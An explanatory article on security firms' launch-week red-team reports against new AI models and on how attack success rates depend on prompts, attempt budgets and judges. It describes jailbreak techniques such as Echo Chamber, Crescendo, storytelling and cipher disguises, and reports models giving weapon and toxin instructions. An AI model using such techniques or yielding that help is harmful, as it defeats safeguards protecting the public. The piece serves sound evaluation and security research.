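# Security vendors' red-team reports on newly released AI models

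## What launch-week red-team reports are and who publishes them

When a developer such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or DeepSeek releases a major AI model, companies that sell AI security products often attack it straight away and publish what they managed to make it do. A launch-week red-team report is one of these accounts, published within hours or days of the release, or while the release still leads the news, by a security firm that had no part in building the model.

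GPT-5 drew several such reports at once. OpenAI released the model on 7 August 2025 after training it with a new method, "safe completions", which aims for a useful answer inside safety limits instead of a flat refusal. A spokesperson said the model had undergone about 5,000 hours of internal and external red teaming. At least three groups claimed to have broken its safeguards within a day, according to SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method*. Jordà (2025), at the start-up NeuralTrust, described in *GPT-5 Jailbreak with Echo Chamber and Storytelling* a three-message conversation that ended in instructions for a Molotov cocktail. Tenable, a larger security company, got similar instructions with four questions. SPLX's *GPT-5 Under Fire* (2025) covered more than 1,000 attack scenarios and gave the model very low marks. OpenAI replied to SC Media in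 general terms, saying that it takes steps to reduce malicious use and keeps improving its safeguards.

### Jailbreaks, system prompts and guardrails

A jailbreak is an input or conversation that gets a model to give help its developer meant it to withhold. In these reports that help is usually dangerous, but a harmless example is easier to follow. Suppose a developer has trained a model never to reveal the murderer in a detective novel. The model politely refuses users who ask outright, but if a user gets the name anyway, by whatever wording, they have jailbroken it. Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weak points before somebody hostile does. Here, the developer might pay ten people to spend a week trying to get the model to name murderers.

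An attack can come in one message or in many. If a user wants a model to reveal the murderer in a mystery novel, a single-turn attack might ask for the blurb of a sequel in which the murderer gets out of prison, in the hope that the model fills in the name. In a multi-turn attack, the user might discuss the butler's alibi, then the gardener's, then the niece's, until only one suspect remains, without any single message looking like a request for the ending. The definition in SiliconANGLE's *Researchers jailbreak GPT-5 with multi-turn Echo Chamber storytelling* (2025) includes the phrase "over multiple turns". That fits NeuralTrust's conversation but is too narrow in general, because SPLX also got GPT-5 to comply by disguising the text of a prompt.

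The choice between the two kinds of attack affects the results. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) of Cisco ran both on a group of closed models, which their developers do not let others download. The two tests together ranked the models differently from either test alone.

Most people use a model only as part of a hosted product, which is a service that somebody runs for users, with other layers around the model. A bookshop building a website assistant on the detective-novel model would first write a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user writes anything. The prompt might tell the assistant to recommend books in stock, be cheerful and never discuss endings. The shop might also buy a guardrail product, which is software that filters what goes into or comes out of a model, and set it to block any reply that names a murderer. Testers call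 the model "raw" when they attack it with no system prompt or outside filters, so that only its training can keep it from naming the murderer.

A tester who attacks the raw model can therefore find a fault that no customer of the bookshop would run into. The GPT-5 reports differ in what they tested. SPLX tested three set-ups: no system prompt, a basic one, and one that SPLX had strengthened with its own tool. Its most quoted verdict, "nearly unusable for enterprise out of the box", applies to the raw model. Jordà names gpt-5-chat as the target. Tenable wrote of misusing "ChatGPT-5", which suggests it tested the hosted product that the public uses.

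### The publishers

Three of the firms are start-ups. The other two are large companies with older businesses.

- SPLX sells automated red teaming, "prompt hardening" (strengthening a customer's system prompt against attack) and guardrails that block unsafe output while a product is running.
- NeuralTrust sells security for AI agents, including red teaming and an AI gateway, a checkpoint between users and a model; Jordà recommends both.
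- AIM Intelligence, based in Seoul, specialises in red-team testing of AI systems, as Gizbot reported.
- Cisco, the networking company, sells AI Defense, which includes automated tests for weaknesses in models.
- Tenable, which helps companies find weak points in their computer systems, sells Tenable AI Exposure for controlling the AI tools that a company uses or builds.

So each firm sells products or services that a reader worried by its report might buy. The firms are open about this commercial interest, and having it doesn't make their findings false.

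A firm can finish a report within a day of a model's launch largely because it has the attack ready beforehand. Security Boulevard's *It Took a Day for SPLX, NeuralTrust to Jailbreak OpenAI’s GPT-5* reports that in late June 2025 NeuralTrust introduced Echo Chamber, a technique that steers a conversation by building on innocent-looking material from earlier turns. The firm then combined it with Crescendo, a technique that escalates gradually, to attack xAI's Grok 4. For GPT-5, it combined Echo Chamber with storytelling instead, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *GPT-5 Safeguards Bypassed Using Storytelling-Driven Jailbreak*. Tenable also used a version of Crescendo. SPLX had already exposed similar weaknesses in Grok 4 and two Chinese models.

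The tests can also be cheap. Cisco said its test of DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese start-up DeepSeek, cost less than $50 in total. Launch-week reports mostly show that a known kind of attack still works on a new model. A company about to adopt the model would want to know that, but calling the model "broken" overstates the finding.

### How soon the reports appear

The table lists seven reports on five models, in order of the model's release.

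| Model | Released | Reported | Days between | Publisher | Headline claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 31 January 2025 | 11 | Cisco | "100% attack success rate" |
| Grok-4 | 9 July 2025 | about 11 July 2025 | about 2 | NeuralTrust | Jailbroken 48 hours after its debut |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 8 August 2025 | 1 | SPLX | Raw model "nearly unusable for enterprise" |
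| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 8 August 2025 | 1 | NeuralTrust | Jailbroken with no openly malicious prompt |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 August 2025 | 4 | Tenable | Jailbroken "within just 24 hours" |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | by 2 December 2025 | 14 at most | AIM Intelligence | Safeguards broken in five minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 10 or 11 February 2026 | 5 or 6 | AIM Intelligence | Safeguards bypassed in 30 minutes |

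Two of the three reports on GPT-5, from SPLX and NeuralTrust, came out on 8 August, within a day of the model's release. Tenable posted its account on 11 August, so its "24 hours" refers to when the firm says it broke the model, and the only evidence for that timing is Tenable's own statement. *Tenable Jailbreaks OpenAI’s GPT-5 Within 24 Hours, Bypassing New Safety Features* (2025), on KBI.Media, shows that the press release was still circulating on 14 August.

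Cisco took much longer. Its post on DeepSeek-R1 came out on 31 January 2025, as Dyos reported in *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts* (2025), and by then R1 had been out for eleven days. Cisco's researchers wrote that R1 had dominated the past week's headlines and that they tested it because few people were discussing its security. Several other security firms reported on R1 in the same days, according to SecurityWeek. The timing followed the press coverage more closely than the release, so a definition of "launch week" that stopped at seven days would exclude one of the best-known examples.

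The dates for AIM Intelligence are less certain. Google began rolling out Gemini 3 in November 2025, as Notebookcheck reported. Android Magazine (2025) reported the jailbreak on 2 December, citing the Korean *Maeil Business Newspaper*, so the original claim may be somewhat older. Thompson (2026), in *The Memo*, announced the release of Claude Opus 4.6 within hours, on 5 February. The five-day gap comes from Intelligibberish's *Claude Opus 4.6 Jailbroken in 30 Minutes, Produced Bioweapon Instructions* (2026), a weaker source that dates the release to 6 February, so the table gives a range.

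Tenable counted its headline time from the model's release, while AIM counted from when its researchers started work. AIM's five minutes, which Android Authority repeated from the Korean newspaper, is how long they took to get past Google's protections. AIM published neither its prompts nor its full results for Gemini 3 Pro, as Gizbot noted, so outsiders cannot tell how much preparation the researchers did beforehand.

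Times like these depend heavily on what the attacker asks for. According to *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, developers have worked to protect their models against a subset of dangerous requests, and requests outside that subset can take the nonprofit's testers only about ten minutes. A model can therefore look robust in its system card (the developer's own safety document) while people online post alarming output soon after launch. Times also vary by developer. Some companies' latest models took the testers around 30 minutes and others around five hours. AIM's claims would be serious if anyone else could check them, because they concern smallpox and sarin, which are presumably among the better-guarded subjects and probably much harder requests than a Molotov cocktail.

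The table ends in February 2026, but people continued to break newly released models after that. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, as Schenck reported in *Anthropic's too-scary-to-release AI hacking tool is actually coming out* (2026). A lone researcher, not a vendor, claimed that the model's filters were broken in under 48 hours, according to Europa Press' *Vulneran la seguridad de Claude Fable 5 en menos de 48 horas* (2026). A jailbreak technique for Fable 5 prompted US export controls, as Poireault reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (2026).

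For GPT-6, whose first system card dates from 3 September 2026, and for Claude Fable 5.2, no vendor's launch-week jailbreak report seems to have made the news. One may still exist on a company blog that the press ignored. Other kinds of testing have covered some of the same ground:

- OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections on static jailbreaks (a fixed set of attacks) and multi-turn ones.
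- The AI security company Gray Swan runs its own private benchmarks on new releases and posts the results in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which by late November had entries for GPT-6.2 Astra and several versions of Gemini 4.
- At FAR.AI, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, published a test of that Chinese model on 9 November.

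It is hard to say whether vendors have lost interest in quick reports or the press has. Cisco, at least, has moved towards longer studies, such as the one by Conley and Chang.

### One conversation, a sampled benchmark, a scorecard

The reports in the table take three forms. In the first, NeuralTrust and Tenable each showed one successful conversation. Jordà acknowledges that the GPT-5 test used a single objective, chosen "to validate feasibility", and that the results are "qualitative". AIM's claims take a similar form, but it shows less of the evidence.

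For Cisco's report on DeepSeek-R1, researchers drew 50 prompts at random from HarmBench, a public set of 400 harmful behaviors released in 2024, and ran an automated attack for each. They reported the attack success rate (ASR), the share of prompts for which they judged the attack to have worked.

SPLX produced a scorecard that grouped its test scenarios into four categories (security, safety, business alignment and trustworthiness) and gave the model a score for each, plus an overall score. Some of the scenarios have little to do with danger. Those under "business alignment", for example, test whether a company's assistant will promote a competitor.

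News stories tend to treat these forms as equivalent. SecurityWeek's *Red Teams Jailbreak GPT-5 With Ease, Warn It's 'Nearly Unusable' for Enterprise* presents NeuralTrust's one conversation and SPLX's thousand scenarios as findings of the same kind, and gives one lesson from both, that the raw GPT-5 should be treated with extreme caution. The advice may be sound, but the two reports don't support it equally. A conversation shows that a model gave a certain answer at least once. A sampled benchmark also measures how often an attack works, but only for those prompts and that method. A scorecard rates the whole model, and the rating depends on which scenarios the vendor chose and how it weighted them. Readers need to know how far each kind of result holds for other requests and for the product that people actually use.

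## How an attack success rate is computed and when two can be compared

The percentages in vendors' reports, such as Cisco's 100% for DeepSeek-R1, are usually attack success rates (ASRs). An ASR depends on several choices that testers make, so it can change even when the model and the attack stay the same. Promptfoo, which itself makes red-teaming tools, says in its blog post *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers* that these choices can shift an ASR by 50 percentage points or more.

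### From base prompts to a percentage

A tester who wants an ASR goes through six steps:

1. Choose the base prompts, the plain harmful requests that the attack tries to get answered. Many testers take them from a public set such as HarmBench.
2. Transform each base prompt with the attack, for example by rewording it, adding text to it or spreading it over a conversation. To get a baseline, the tester sends it unchanged.
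3. Set the attempt budget, which is how many tries each base prompt gets before it counts as a failure.
4. Send the prompts to the model and collect the responses. The model's settings matter here, including its system prompt and its temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into its choice of words.
5. Have a judge mark each response as a success or a failure. The judge may be a person, a simple rule or another model.
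6. Aggregate the marks into one number.

The last step can be done in several ways. In the example of the model that must never reveal the murderer in a detective novel, suppose a tester picks ten novels and tries five wordings on each, which makes 50 attempts. Eight attempts get the murderer's name, across six of the novels. The success rate per attempt is 16%, but the usual ASR would be 60%, because the tester got the answer for six of the ten novels. If the best single wording worked on three novels, a tester who reported only that wording would have 30%. A vendor could report any of these three figures as its attack success rate, although they all come from the same 50 responses.

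Despite the name, then, an ASR normally counts goals met, not attacks that worked, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. As a formula:

ASR = (base prompts with at least one response that the judge marked as a success) ÷ (all base prompts)

A tester can therefore raise the ASR without improving the attack, by making each goal easier to meet. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) argues that the figure for the best single wording, by contrast, hides how much of the model is exposed. In the example, a developer who blocked only the best wording would still leave at least three novels open to the other four wordings.

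If the tester tuned the attack on the same base prompts that the ASR covers, the attack will usually look stronger than it would on fresh requests.

### How the attempt budget raises the rate

A model's responses vary from one try to the next, so a request that fails once may succeed later. If every try has the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K tries is:

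1 − (1 − p)^K

With p = 0.02, a tester who tries each request once (K = 1) would report a success rate of about 2%. Trying each request 50 times (K = 50) would raise the reported rate to about 64% for the same model. The table gives the chance of at least one success for a few other values.

| Chance per try | 1 try | 10 tries | 50 tries | 392 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 32% |
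| 1% | 1% | 10% | 39% | 98% |
| 2% | 2% | 18% | 64% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | 99% | over 99.9% |

The last column comes from a comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues critiqued. In 2023, Huang and colleagues introduced an attack that leaves the request unchanged and varies the model's sampling settings. They compared it with an older attack, which searches for a string of text to add to the request, and reported ASRs of 0.89 for their own and 0.31 for the older one on Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat. But their attack drew eight responses at each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and kept the one that a scoring model rated highest. The older attack drew only one. With 392 tries, even a request that has a 1% chance per try will almost certainly succeed, so the gap between 0.89 and 0.31 can't show which attack is better. A fairer test would have given the older attack 392 tries as well.

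Chouldechova and colleagues then repeated the experiment, collecting 49 responses to each prompt at every setting. With one try per prompt, the ASR for the 13B model stayed near 0.2 at all but the highest temperatures, but the best-of-49 rate climbed as the temperature rose. On the smaller 7B version, the one-try rate also rose with temperature. They conclude that the settings by themselves did little to raise the 13B model's ASR, and that most of the gain came from combining more random output with many tries.

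The one-try rate can stay flat while the best-of-49 rate climbs, because the best-of-49 rate also depends on how the chance of success is spread across prompts. Suppose that 20 prompts in 100 always succeed and the other 80 never do. The ASR is 20% with one try and still 20% with 49. If instead each of the 100 prompts has a 20% chance, the one-try ASR is still 20%, but practically all of the prompts will succeed at least once in 49 tries. Raising the temperature moved the model partway towards this even spread, as many prompts became less likely to succeed but fewer had no chance at all.

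Some elaborate jailbreaks may owe much of their success to repetition. Chouldechova and colleagues tested this using 160 base prompts from an evaluation by Chu and colleagues, which had compared 17 jailbreaks at roughly 50 tries each. They sent each prompt unaltered to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times at a very high temperature and got an ASR of 0.83. The best of the 17 jailbreaks had reached 0.88 on that model, and most had stayed below 0.6. The two teams used different judges, so the exact gap means little. Still, an attack that takes 50 tries ought to beat 50 plain repeats of the question, and readers can't tell whether it does if a report omits this baseline.

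The effect doesn't depend on extreme settings. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 plain requests to Llama 2 7B Chat at a common default temperature. None succeeded with one try each, but with 100 tries each, half succeeded at least once, according to the strictest of their three judges. Llama 2 7B Chat is a small model from 2023, and newer models may well have a much lower chance of success per try, but the same arithmetic applies to any model whose responses vary.

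Changing the budget can also reverse a ranking. In another of their tests, Nguyen and colleagues compared two attacks on Vicuna, a small open model. Automated rephrasing scored 64% with up to 25 responses per goal, and a fictional scenario scored 32% with one. When they allowed both up to five responses, the scenario scored 66% and rephrasing 16%. This doesn't isolate the effect of the budget, because they also cut the number of separate searches the rephrasing attack could run.

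Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, provide a cleaner case. They ran two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, and the one that did worse with a single try had overtaken the other by the fifteenth. They explain this by the spread of success chances across prompts, which they model with a standard statistical curve, the Beta distribution. From it they derive a rule for estimating the ASR at a large number of tries, N, from the ASR at a smaller number, n:

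1 − ASR(N) ≈ (1 − ASR(n)) × (n/N)^a

The left side is the share of goals still unmet after N tries. The exponent a is estimated from the data, and it is small when many prompts rarely succeed. For example, if half of the goals are met within 100 tries and a is 0.4, about 80% will be met within 1,000. Using 100 tries per prompt, Feng and colleagues predicted the ASR at 1,000 tries with an average error of under two percentage points, compared with about twelve for a simpler method. A vendor could therefore publish a curve of ASR against the number of tries without running thousands of tries per prompt.

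An ASR from a large budget is still valid, because people who want dangerous help can ask again and probably won't give up after one refusal. The one-try rate is more useful to a company that wants to know how its assistant will treat ordinary users, while the large-budget rate is more useful for judging what a determined attacker could get, though a hosted service may not allow thousands of tries. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger et al., 2026) left out commercial models partly because submitting harmful queries often led to account suspensions. Some testers avoid choosing a budget by estimating what a reliable jailbreak would cost an attacker, as FAR.AI does in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

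### Avoiding a refusal and giving useful help

The simplest judge searches a response for phrases such as "I can't help with that" and counts the attack as a success if it finds none. It only detects whether the model refused, so it can record a success when the response gives no useful harmful help. For example, if the detective-novel model named the wrong character or wrote about the history of crime fiction, this judge would record a jailbreak even though the user had learned nothing about the murderer.

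The best-known attempt to fix this is StrongREJECT, a set of 313 prompts with its own judge, which Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. They had tried to reproduce a published attack that translated requests into a language with few speakers and claimed a 43% ASR against GPT-4. The answers they got were mostly vacuous or incoherent. Their judge therefore scores each response like this:

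score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The judge rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, each from 1 to 5, and both ratings are then rescaled to between 0 and 1. A refusal scores zero, and so does an answer that complies but has no substance.

Souly and colleagues compared nine automated judges with human ratings of 1,361 responses. On a scale from 0 to 1, the judge that matched refusal phrases overstated attack success by 0.48 on average. The HarmBench judge and the main StrongREJECT judge each overstated it by about 0.01 on average.

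Two years later, the choice of judge still makes a large difference. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three small models and scored the results with phrase matching, a trained classifier and a language model following StrongREJECT's instructions. Translation into little-spoken languages scored 96.0% with phrase matching, the highest of the eight attacks, and 2.7% with the StrongREJECT instructions, the lowest. The researchers read 50 of the final responses from Vicuna, and in 31 the model had only translated the request back into English.

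No judge in Nguyen and colleagues' study was always the strictest. The trained classifier gave the fictional scenario a success rate of 0%, whereas the judge using the StrongREJECT instructions gave it 37.3%. The study had no independent human labels to settle such disagreements. *GuidedBench* (2025) tries to reduce them with written guidelines for each question, so that the judge mostly has to read the response and pick out information.

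Souly and colleagues also suspected that jailbreaks make a model less capable. They tested this on a model without safety training. Because it would answer harmful requests even without a jailbreak, any change in its scores had to come from the quality of its answers. The jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals in other models tended to make this model's answers worse. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić and colleagues (2025) measured this loss separately from the success rate. They instructed a model to refuse questions with known answers, such as school mathematics problems, and then jailbroke it. The "tax" is the fraction of its normal accuracy that the model loses when jailbroken.

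This tax has fallen sharply as models have improved. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) applied 28 jailbreaks to Claude models answering multiple-choice science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal performance, while Claude Opus 4.6, at its maximum thinking setting, lost 7.7%. This is partly because many of the jailbreaks disguise the question in a cipher, which the stronger models decode more reliably.

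The remaining loss was larger on multi-step reasoning questions than on recall questions. In a preliminary test of a longer task the model had to carry out itself, Zhu and colleagues found that some of the jailbreaks caused an average loss of 40%. Multiple-choice questions are also an imperfect stand-in for the help an attacker would want. Still, someone has to check the answers, because it is no longer safe to guess that many jailbroken answers from the strongest models are useless, as a sceptical reader could reasonably have done in 2024.

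### How judge errors change the number

Even a judge with a sensible definition of success makes mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for their effect when each base prompt gets one try:

E(ASR) = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α)

- E(ASR) is the rate that the tester should expect to report, averaged over many repetitions of the test.
- α is the true rate, the share of goals that the attack really meets.
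- TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of real successes that the judge marks as successes.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of real failures that the judge marks as successes.

Suppose the true ASR is 10%, and the judge has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.2. Out of 1,000 goals, the attack achieves 100, and the judge correctly marks 90 of them as successes. It also wrongly marks 180 of the 900 failures as successes. The reported ASR will be 27%, and two-thirds of the successes counted in it will be false positives.

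The same judge distorts the ASR most for the safest models. If an attack never works, the judge will still produce an ASR of 20%. If the attack works 90% of the time, the ASR will be 83%, slightly too low. A tester who knows both error rates can recover the true success rate, α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR). But according to Chouldechova and colleagues, jailbreak studies rarely check how well the judge performs on each model they test.

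Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, measured the error rates of four real judges on 596 responses that people had already labelled. HarmBench's own classifier flagged 97.4% of the harmful responses, but 16.5% of the responses it flagged were harmless. Those figures imply an FPR of about 0.16, close to the example above. The other three judges were small general-purpose models instructed to grade responses, and they flagged only 6%, 17% and 65% of the harmful ones. Gao didn't refine the instructions or test a large commercial model, so a vendor's judge may be much better than these, but the vendor would have to show that it is.

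Gao suggests correcting an ASR by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that really are harmful. This simple correction can mislead because precision depends on what share of all the responses are harmful. The judge in the example above would have a precision of 82% on a set in which half of the responses were harmful. Multiplying the reported 27% by 0.82 gives 22%, which is still more than double the true rate.

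A judge's error rate may also differ from one set of responses to another. Schwinn and colleagues ran five attacks on four open models and used a StrongREJECT judge to flag harmful responses. Human raters checked 6,642 of the flagged responses and considered only 1,437 (22%) harmful, although the paper's text mistakenly gives 22% as the harmless share. On an even mix of harmful and harmless responses from this collection, four widely used judges did little better than chance. HarmBench's classifier, which was right 90% of the time in Gao's test, was right only 45% of the time on one group of responses. The result means that judges are least accurate on disputed responses, which determine many ASRs. It doesn't mean that they do this badly across a whole test, because the first judge had already removed the obvious refusals, which made this collection unusually hard.

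A judge's false positives also accumulate over repeated attempts, just as real successes do. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless responses, and its errors are independent, 50 harmless responses to one request have a 64% chance of producing at least one "success". Schwinn and colleagues found this pattern in an attack that makes up to 10,000 tries per request. In one comparison, it had the highest ASR of all the attacks before they corrected for the judge's precision, and the lowest afterwards. They recommend collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first.

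A judge may also make different kinds of mistakes on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two models that each have a true ASR of 50%, and a judge that classifies 80% of each model's responses correctly. Because the judge's mistakes differ between the two, it gives one model an ASR of 60% and the other 46%. Something similar seems to have happened in published results they cite. A rule-based judge gave Claude Haiku an ASR of 24% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40%, while a judge based on ChatGPT gave them 64% and 36%, so which model appeared safer depended on the judge.

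When the judge is a language model, its temperature adds noise, because the same response can get different verdicts on different runs. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, Qualcomm, 2026) compared the usual single verdict with a stricter rule that required ten harmful verdicts in a row. The stricter rule lowered ASRs by 12 to 24 points. Under that rule, one attack had an ASR of 86% when the judge's temperature was zero and 32% when it was one. The test used only ten prompts, so the sizes of these differences are rough. The repeated verdicts agreed at a temperature of zero, so using that setting is an easy remedy.

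### When a comparison is fair

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two ASRs can be meaningfully compared if they meet two conditions. One is conceptual coherence, which means the two rates must estimate quantities that make sense to compare. They give the analogy of a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new drug with three-year survival under the old one. More patients would make both figures more precise, but the comparison would still be meaningless. Comparing a rate based on the best of 392 responses with one based on a single response has the same flaw.

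The other condition is measurement validity, meaning that each ASR must accurately measure what the tester says it measures. Judge error and badly chosen base prompts both threaten this. The 160 prompts from Chu and colleagues were supposed to violate the usage policies of major AI companies, but one asks how the subscription model of adult websites works. The test would count a model that explains this as unsafe, even though the model has broken no reasonable rule.

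Chouldechova and colleagues compared each of the ten prompts about political activities with OpenAI's policy at the time. They found that complying would clearly break the policy in one case, might break it in seven and clearly would not in two. Many of the prompts are only questions about whether the model can do something, so a harmless "yes" might count as a success. Chu and colleagues had reported ASRs above 0.80 for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in this category and treated them as a failure to enforce OpenAI's ban. The same problem affects the ASR of 0.83 that Chouldechova and colleagues got for Llama 2 by repeating plain questions, because it comes from the same 160 prompts. That result is therefore better evidence for their point about repetition than for how safe Llama 2 is.

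Prompt sets have other faults that affect comparisons:

- Near-duplicates count one weakness several times. Souly and colleagues found that 24 of the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a popular set, ask for bomb-making instructions.
- Categories differ in difficulty. A model may score worse on hate speech than on crime only because the prompts about hate speech are easier to answer without breaking a rule, or easier for the attack to disguise.
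- Small sets give imprecise rates. Souly and colleagues calculate that 313 prompts pin down an average score to within about 5 points, with 90% confidence, in the worst case. The same calculation for 50 prompts gives about 12 points.

Using one procedure for everything removes some of these problems. In its *jailbreak v0.5 whitepaper*, MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops benchmarks, measures how often a system responds safely to ordinary test prompts, measures it again under attack with the same judges, and reports the difference as a "Resilience Gap". This is better than comparing numbers from unrelated tests, but the judges' error rates may still differ between the two measurements. An attack can change the style of a model's responses as well as their content, and a judge may make more mistakes on the new style.

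These objections apply to rates, and Chouldechova and colleagues exempt red teaming that only sets out to find an example of bad behavior. For testers who do publish rates, they recommend defining success in advance, checking the base prompts against that definition and reporting the judge's performance separately for each model and attack. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, also offer guidelines for reducing noise and bias at each stage of a test, and Nguyen and colleagues add advice on budgets and baselines. Before anyone can compare a report's ASR with another, the report must state at least:

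- which base prompts the tester used, how many there were, how the tester chose them and what rule a helpful answer to each would break;
- which version of the model the tester attacked, with what system prompt, filters and temperature;
- what kind of attack it was, and whether the tester tuned it on the same prompts;
- how many responses each base prompt got, and what ASR the same number of plain repeats would give;
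- what a response had to contain to count as a success;
- who or what judged the responses, and how often that judge agreed with people on responses from the same model and attack;
- whether the percentage counts goals or responses, and how large its margin of error is.

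## Reports that rest on one successful conversation

Some reports published in the week of a model's launch show, or only describe, a conversation in which the model gave help it should have withheld. Five well-known examples come from three firms: NeuralTrust on Grok-4 and GPT-5, Tenable on GPT-5, and AIM Intelligence on Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Only the Grok-4 report gives success rates, and it omits the number of attempts.

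### What the firms tested and disclosed

The results table in NeuralTrust's GPT-5 post has one row, with the topic "Molotov" and the outcome "Successful instance observed". Jordà ran the test by hand and printed a shortened version of the conversation with the instructions removed. Jordà doesn't say how many conversations failed. Some probably did, because the post reports that the "strongest progress" came with certain kinds of story, which implies that Jordà tried several.

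Tenable shows its four-question conversation in screenshots and doesn't mention any failed attempts either.

*Grok-4 Jailbreak* (Pignati, 2025) gives success rates of 67% for a Molotov cocktail, 50% for methamphetamine and 30% for a toxin. The researchers picked these goals by hand from the paper that introduced Crescendo, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Grok-4 Jailbroken Two Days After Release Using Combined Attack*. Pignati says some early attempts failed because Grok-4 flagged the conversation, but not how many, or whether the percentages include them.

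Without the number of attempts, the rates are hard to interpret. A rate of 67% could mean two successes in three attempts, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 9% to 99% (at 95% confidence), or 20 in 30, which narrows the range to between 47% and 83%. A rate of 30% requires at least ten attempts, and ten attempts can't produce 67%. If every goal got the same number of attempts, that number was at least 30, and the researchers would have held at least 90 conversations by hand in two days. More likely, the number differed from goal to goal.

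These rates are also per attempt. The attack met each of the three goals at least once, so the usual attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of goals met, would be 100% for the same conversations.

AIM disclosed the least. It published no technical report on Gemini 3 Pro, and all the coverage relied on one Korean news article, as Notebookcheck's *Gemini 3 Pro explains how to make bioweapons and explosives* pointed out. According to Android Authority's *Google's Gemini 3 jailbroken in minutes, and the fallout is alarming* (2025), the researchers got the model to produce instructions for making the smallpox virus, sarin and explosives, and a slide deck mocking its own failure. For Claude Opus 4.6, AIM issued a press release, which CIO Influence ran as *Leading AI Model Claude Opus 4.6 Bypassed in 30 Minutes*. The release mentions sarin and smallpox in one paragraph and anthrax and smallpox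 in another, so even the number of goals is unclear.

| Report | Model tested | Goals | Failed attempts | Evidence shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralTrust on Grok-4 | Grok-4 through its API, no system prompt | 3 | Mentioned but not counted | Rates without the number of attempts |
| NeuralTrust on GPT-5 | gpt-5-chat | 1 | Not disclosed | Shortened conversation, instructions removed |
| Tenable on GPT-5 | "GPT-5" or "ChatGPT-5", exact version not given | 1 | Not disclosed | Screenshots |
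| AIM on Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro, set-up not given | At least 3 | Not disclosed | None |
| AIM on Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6, set-up not given | 2 or more | Not disclosed | None |

None of the five accounts mentions notifying the developer before publication. Tenable writes that OpenAI "is implementing fixes", but doesn't say that OpenAI was responding to Tenable's finding.

### What one success can and can't prove

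A single success disproves the claim that a model never gives a certain kind of help. SME Channels' *Tenable Jailbreaks OpenAI’s GPT-5 Within 24 Hrs* quotes Tomer Avni, a vice-president at Tenable, as saying that the bypass "proves that even the most advanced AI is not foolproof". One conversation is enough to prove that, and the result can be useful. If the bookshop with the detective-novel assistant would lose a lot of money from one leaked ending, it now knows not to rely on the model's training alone.

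One conversation doesn't show how often the model fails, because it could look exactly the same whether it was the tester's first attempt or fiftieth. Suppose a tester publishes a conversation in which the detective-novel model names the murderer. If that was the only attempt, the chance of success per attempt is probably at least 5%, because a model with a lower chance would name the murderer on a first attempt less than one time in twenty. If the tester had already failed 49 times, the best estimate would be 2%.

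The transcript of a successful conversation can also leave out refusals that happened along the way. In *The Echo Chamber Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreak*, a later NeuralTrust paper, Alobaid, Jordà Roca and colleagues (2026) describe testing five models by hand, with up to four attempts at each task. When a model refused a question, they usually edited the question and sent it again, or started a new chat if the interface didn't allow editing. A reader who saw only the final exchange would not know about the refusals. The GPT-5 post doesn't say whether Jordà did this, so its short, smooth conversation isn't good evidence that the model complied easily.

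Published reports also overrepresent successful attacks, because many people attack every major model and usually only those who succeed have something to publish. If 100 testers each had a 3% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 95%. We should therefore expect somebody to publish a jailbreak in launch week even if the model resists almost everyone who tries.

A single success against each model also isn't enough to rank them. SecurityWeek wrote that the same researchers jailbroke Grok-4 in two days and then GPT-5 in 24 hours. The shorter time doesn't establish that GPT-5 is weaker, because by August the researchers had had another month of practice, and they used a different combination of techniques.

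NeuralTrust's Grok-4 page, last updated in October 2026, more explicitly compares Grok-4's 30–67% with 10% for a "hardened" GPT-4o. Pignati says that Grok-4 had no system prompt. A "hardened" model usually has a strengthened one, so the prompt might explain the whole difference. Pignati also doesn't say which goals or how many attempts produced the 10%.

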